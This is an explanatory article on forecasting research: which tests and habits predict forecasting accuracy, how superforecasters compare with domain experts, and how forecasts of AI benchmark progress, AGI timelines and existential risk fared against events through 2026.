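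Average test scores had a correlation of 0.70 with forecasting accuracy in the first group, and the researchers' model gave a correlation of about 0.67 in the second. With a correlation of 0.67, the chance of picking the better of two forecasters is about 73%. The full set of tests took 103 minutes, but a 17-minute selection had a correlation of 0.61 in the first group. One of the most efficient tests measured denominator neglect, the tendency to think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because nine is the bigger number.

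These correlations are about three times as large as the 2015 figure for intelligence. The tests may be better, but the task was also different. The forecasts were numerical, like many of the tests, and people did not spend months deciding which questions to revisit. The first group came from Facebook and probably varied more in ability than the Good Judgment Project's graduates. Careless participants could also have raised the correlations, because they would probably do badly on both the tests and the forecasts. Merkle and colleagues found that the tests generally gave more information about weak forecasters than about strong ones.

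*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint by Mark Himmelstein and others, describes the institute's finished test. According to its abstract, the one-hour test explains 75% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 41% for the full 2015 model. The top fifth of test-takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. However, an employer who accepted only people scoring above the 75th percentile would have rejected a third of the superforecasters.

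The test includes real forecasting questions as well as puzzles, so part of its success comes from measuring past forecasts. In a summary in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, a participant in the Good Judgment Project gives a lower total of just over 60%, with around 40% from the cognitive tasks alone. The participant adds that users must wait a month or more for the forecasting questions to be settled.

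### The findings reach AI forecasting

People who study AI had begun to use the 2015 paper before most of these results appeared. In July 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo reproduced the paper's table of correlations and its structural equation model in a post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He thought the data could help readers decide "whose predictions to trust" and make better predictions themselves.

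A companion page by AI Impacts ranks the practices and traits associated with good forecasts, in a rough order that combines importance with confidence in the evidence:

1. a good record in the same broad field
2. repeated forecasts on a question
3. time spent deliberating
4. working with a team
5. intelligence
6. expertise in the field
7. an hour of training
8. high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test
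9. active open-mindedness
10. pooling several people's judgments
11. giving exact probabilities
12. taking the "outside view", which means starting from comparison classes
13. breaking a question into parts that are easier to estimate
14. Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a probability according to how strongly new evidence favors one answer over another
15. practice

Himmelstein and colleagues' results support putting past performance first. The second item matters less for a one-off forecast about the distant future. The sixth is easy to misread, because the 2015 study's current-affairs quiz was very different from a test of professional expertise.

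Kokotajlo argued that the practices look like "general truth-finding skills rather than cheap hacks" that work only in geopolitics or over short periods. His main evidence was that forecasters' accuracy was consistent across the tournament's diverse questions. If the benefits carry over to forecasts about AI, they could be large. In the tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, and 300 days' warning of an important AI milestone would be very valuable, according to the companion page.

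He also acknowledged that the questions were mainly about geopolitical events at most a few years away. The research therefore did not directly show whether anyone can predict the events that interest AI Impacts, or whether using comparison classes helps to predict them. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell toward chance as forecasts approached five years ahead.

This caveat weakens the argument from diversity. A question about Greek debt differs from one about a North Korean missile test, but both close within months and depend on published news, and the answer is often that little will change. Consistent skill across such questions is good evidence that a forecaster will do well on the next one, but much weaker evidence that they will do well on questions about a technology that may have no close precedent. The companion page mentions a possible way to connect the two,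 which Tetlock had proposed but not yet tested. Forecasters would find precise, short-term questions whose answers bear on the larger one, and forecast those.

### Top forecasters against experts

Both AI Impacts pages repeat the claim that the Good Judgment Project beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25 to 30%. If amateurs could do that, a superforecaster might be a better guide to AI than an AI researcher. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a consultancy, examined the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022).

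The claim became public in November 2013, when the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported leaked results. The study people usually cite for it is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. They compared the project's forecasts with a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where analysts traded on events and the prices served as probabilities. The market's average Brier score was 0.23 and the project's best method scored 0.15, an improvement of about 35%.

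Leech and Yagudin argue that much of this gap may come from how the two sides combined their forecasts. The project's best method gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and strong test results, then pushed the combined probability toward 0 or 1. The analysts had only their market, which apparently had little trading. The project's own market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Nobody had applied the same statistical method to both groups, which a fair test would require.

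The study also had no group made up only of superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed this after readers challenged the review on the point. Mellers and co-authors had written in 2017 that superforecasters beat the analysts by roughly 30%. In a public reply, *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, the company acknowledged that its website had added to the confusion and that it had no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

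The analysts may not have been acting as experts. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, responded to the review by pointing out that intelligence analysts specialize. A specialist on the Horn of Africa who bets on the price of the ruble is an amateur on that question. Leech found a similar problem with Tetlock's 2005 book. Its "dilettantes" had doctorates and were forecasting outside their own specialties, and they did far better than undergraduates, though many people remember the book as showing that generalists match experts.

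Beyond this case, Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compared the two groups. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, also unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. In a later article for the Institute for Progress, *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, Arb concluded that the top forecasters seem slightly better than domain experts, a much smaller advantage than the 30% claim implies.

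The review took about two person-weeks and describes most of its conclusions as uncertain. It gives only 40% confidence to its suggestion that expertise could matter a good deal in complex fields such as machine learning. It reasons that predicting how AI systems will improve as developers make them larger requires understanding how those systems work. It proposes recruiting machine learning researchers who are keen to forecast, then keeping those whose forecasts turn out to be accurate.

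## Forecasts of AI progress checked against events, 2021–2026

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how AI systems would do on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Their largest error was on MATH, a collection of problems from high school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected this to rise to about 13% by June 2022, but it rose to 50%. They overestimated progress in making image-recognition systems harder to fool.

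Steinhardt's exercise could not show whether AI experts would have done better. In a larger tournament the following year, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether people who forecast the next few years well tend to agree about the long-term dangers.

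By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them. Four of the outcomes concerned what AI systems could do. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

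| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were closer on all four questions, but still far off. If the olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 2 × 0.914² = 1.67, and a forecast of 2.3% has a score of 1.91. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.5. The four outcomes are also weaker evidence than they appear, because language models improved faster than expected at several things at once, and a forecaster who misjudged that trend would have missed all four.

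Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with predictions of 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts on both subjects, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology.

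Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that did not occur or about quantities that move slowly. Neither was true of AI benchmarks, so the result does not support predicting AI progress by assuming that nothing will change.

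Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. Even so, the median forecasts were no more accurate than trend extrapolation.

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on existential risk to believe, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This rules out a strong link, but with 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of about 0.15 in either direction, and noise in the accuracy scores could hide a larger one. The scores also combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone who foresaw AI progress but misjudged carbon capture would look average.

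More questions from the tournament close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament collected its forecasts in 2022 and could not track how people changed their minds afterwards. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the institute's next project, a monthly survey that can track such changes. It began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. Its members include 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organizations, along with 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Their pay depends partly on accuracy. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median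 expert spent 44.

Experts and superforecasters agreed on most questions in those surveys. Where they differed, the experts usually expected faster progress. For example, the median expert thought that self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 8% for the median superforecaster. Drug discovery was an exception. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), superforecasters predicted that 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, while experts predicted 25%.

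The average expert on the panel predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the "rapid" progress scenario in 2030 as the best match for events. In that scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and can write a prize-winning novel. Murphy and colleagues described the figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but it is a predicted vote share, not a probability. An expert who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose the scenario would give the same answer as one who was very unsure.

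Like the tournament's forecasters, the panel underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems, so one or two lucky solutions would have made a visible difference to its score. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

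In April and May 2026 the panel again answered a question from its first survey, about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panelists used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which runs up to 10 and puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

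| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between them. They may have responded more to the news, but they may also have moved toward the experts after seeing the results of earlier surveys, which the institute publishes. Nobody will score these forecasts, because the panel's designers considered the question too subjective to settle.

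On other questions in the same survey, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did. The institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, defined as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Both groups gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. This three-year difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of later than 2065.

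Superforecasters and experts also predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and experts said 2030. Both groups expected the task length AI could handle at that success rate to roughly double from 1.5 hours by the end of 2026, to 3.5 hours according to superforecasters and 3.4 according to experts. The evaluation organization METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed, and most of the expected increase came in less than three weeks.

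### Two mathematics forecasts and the results of late 2026

Mathematics offers the clearest comparison with what AI has done since, provided one reads the questions closely.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished math problems from the research group Epoch AI. The panel's question covered Tiers 1 to 3, whose problems typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, but not Tier 4, whose problems take weeks or months. The table gives the median forecasts for the best score any AI system would reach.

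| By the end of | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% |

Superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. The best score was 19% when the panel made these forecasts and 29% when Murphy and colleagues published them in November 2025, but it then rose quickly. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The panel's question is about the easier tiers, so that score does not resolve it. But a system that solves nearly all the hardest problems would probably pass 75% on the rest, a score that the median expert did not expect until the end of 2030. Only 23% of experts had expected a score above 90% by 2030.

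The questions for 2027 and 2030 have not closed, but both superforecasters and experts seem to have underestimated AI here. Some of the experts' written reasons suggest why. One mathematician doubted that language models could ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that it requires a creativity that does not come from patterns in language. Others thought the fastest progress was over. Those who forecast high scores mostly pointed out that scores on older benchmarks had risen from low to near-perfect within about three years. The Good Judgment Project taught people to use this kind of comparison class.

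The second question was whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave almost the same chance for 2030, 20.5% against the experts' 20.4%. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving 10% or less and another quarter giving 50% or more.

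Six of the seven were still open when the panel answered in 2025. In November 2026 AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The panel had given such an event a 10% chance by the end of 2027, and on an ordinary reading it has happened. But the question will probably resolve as "No" for 2027. It requires the Clay Institute to report that the problem has been solved, and the institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in a qualifying publication, so a proof from November 2026 cannot qualify before November 2028. Five mathematicians must also judge whether AI's contribution was original and important, and whether the proof is unlikely to have been possible without it.

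Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and one of the panel's researchers, had noticed the two-year rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the 2027 question resolves "No", his Brier score will be 0.0008 and the median expert's will be 0.02. For the 2030 question, a proof published by the end of 2028 would leave just enough time to satisfy the two-year rule. If the Clay Institute then confirms the proof and the mathematicians credit AI, Mayland will score 0.72 and the median expert 1.28.

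A forecaster could therefore give this question a low probability out of doubt about AI or just from reading the rules carefully. Mayland thought the fine print might explain why other people's forecasts for 2030 were lower than his. In his own forecast, he gave the most weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems. He spent much of his effort deciding how seriously to take Hassabis. A generalist who forecasts AI this way still relies on experts but has to judge which ones to believe.

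### The dispute over deferring to superforecasters

By 2026 this record had led to an online argument about whether superforecasters' opinions on AI should count for much. The critic who started it thought these opinions should hardly change anyone's mind. The critic saw four main reasons to defer to someone: they have a good record on the same subject, they come from a field that reliably selects people for being right, they keep making arguments that prove correct, or they are honest and much smarter than you.

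The critic argued that superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. They have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Becoming a superforecaster is also a much weaker filter than becoming a mathematician, and mathematicians can demonstrate each other's errors. The superforecasters the critic had spoken to were reasonable but knew little about AI, and they relied on arguments such as that new technologies rarely cause extinction. The critic also thought they were not intelligent enough for others to accept their conclusions without following the reasoning. Another participant guessed that 30 to 60% of people working full time on AI safety could become superforecasters if they put in the time.

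A defender replied that one should start with superforecasters' views and then adjust toward those of people with better records. Forecasting the effects of AI requires knowledge of AI capabilities, regulation, and how fast businesses adopt technology, and nobody has a proven record in all three. Accuracy about benchmarks may be weak evidence of accuracy about catastrophe. The defender also called part of the critic's case circular, because the critic relied on contested views about AI to conclude that superforecasters reason badly about it.

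The critic answered that the disagreement was about which comparison to use. New technologies rarely cause extinction, but the critic thinks advanced AI is more like a new and smarter species. The critic agreed that this meant using one's own views to dismiss someone else's, but denied that it was circular, because anyone who defers to people partly for their good arguments has to judge those arguments. This is a fair explanation of why the critic is unpersuaded, but it doesn't help an outsider who wanted to defer because they cannot tell which comparison is right.

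The defender accepted that the benchmark record counts against superforecasters and wanted someone to calculate by how much. The tournament's figures allow a rough estimate. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each of the four AI outcomes gives ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Suppose someone initially thought superforecasters were three times as likely as the experts to have the better picture of AI progress, a probability of 75%. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and the odds would fall from 3 to 1 to 3 to 65, a probability of about 4%. If the outcomes were one surprise counted four times, a typical ratio of 2.8 would apply, and the probability would fall only to about 52%. The truth is probably nearer the second figure, because the outcomes were closely related. That is a substantial adjustment, but it does not justify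 ignoring superforecasters. It also applies only to the speed of AI progress, not to the risk of extinction.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Neither side cited the 2015 study, and they argued about superforecasters as a group. Murphy and colleagues do cite a "Mellers et al. (2015)" for the claim that superforecasters stay accurate from year to year, but that is the companion paper on superforecasters, which has a different set of authors and appeared in a different journal.

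The 2015 results give each side some support. People who knew more about politics forecast it better, which fits the critic's view that someone forecasting AI should know about AI. But the correlation was modest, and doing well on a current-affairs quiz is only analogous to having technical expertise. Direct evidence about AI is mixed. The experts in the 2022 tournament were closer on all four outcomes, but in the later panel, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers made much the same forecasts. If technical knowledge made forecasts of AI much better, the computer scientists should have stood out.

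The defender could point to the 2015 finding that forecasters who revised often were the most accurate, though their first forecasts were no better than anyone else's. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the institute scored people on what they had said by then. Superforecasters had no chance to revise as the news came in, so the test left out one of their main strengths. They might do much better at tracking AI from month to month. That would help little with the risk of extinction by 2100, because anyone deciding what to do about that risk has to use the forecasts people can make now.
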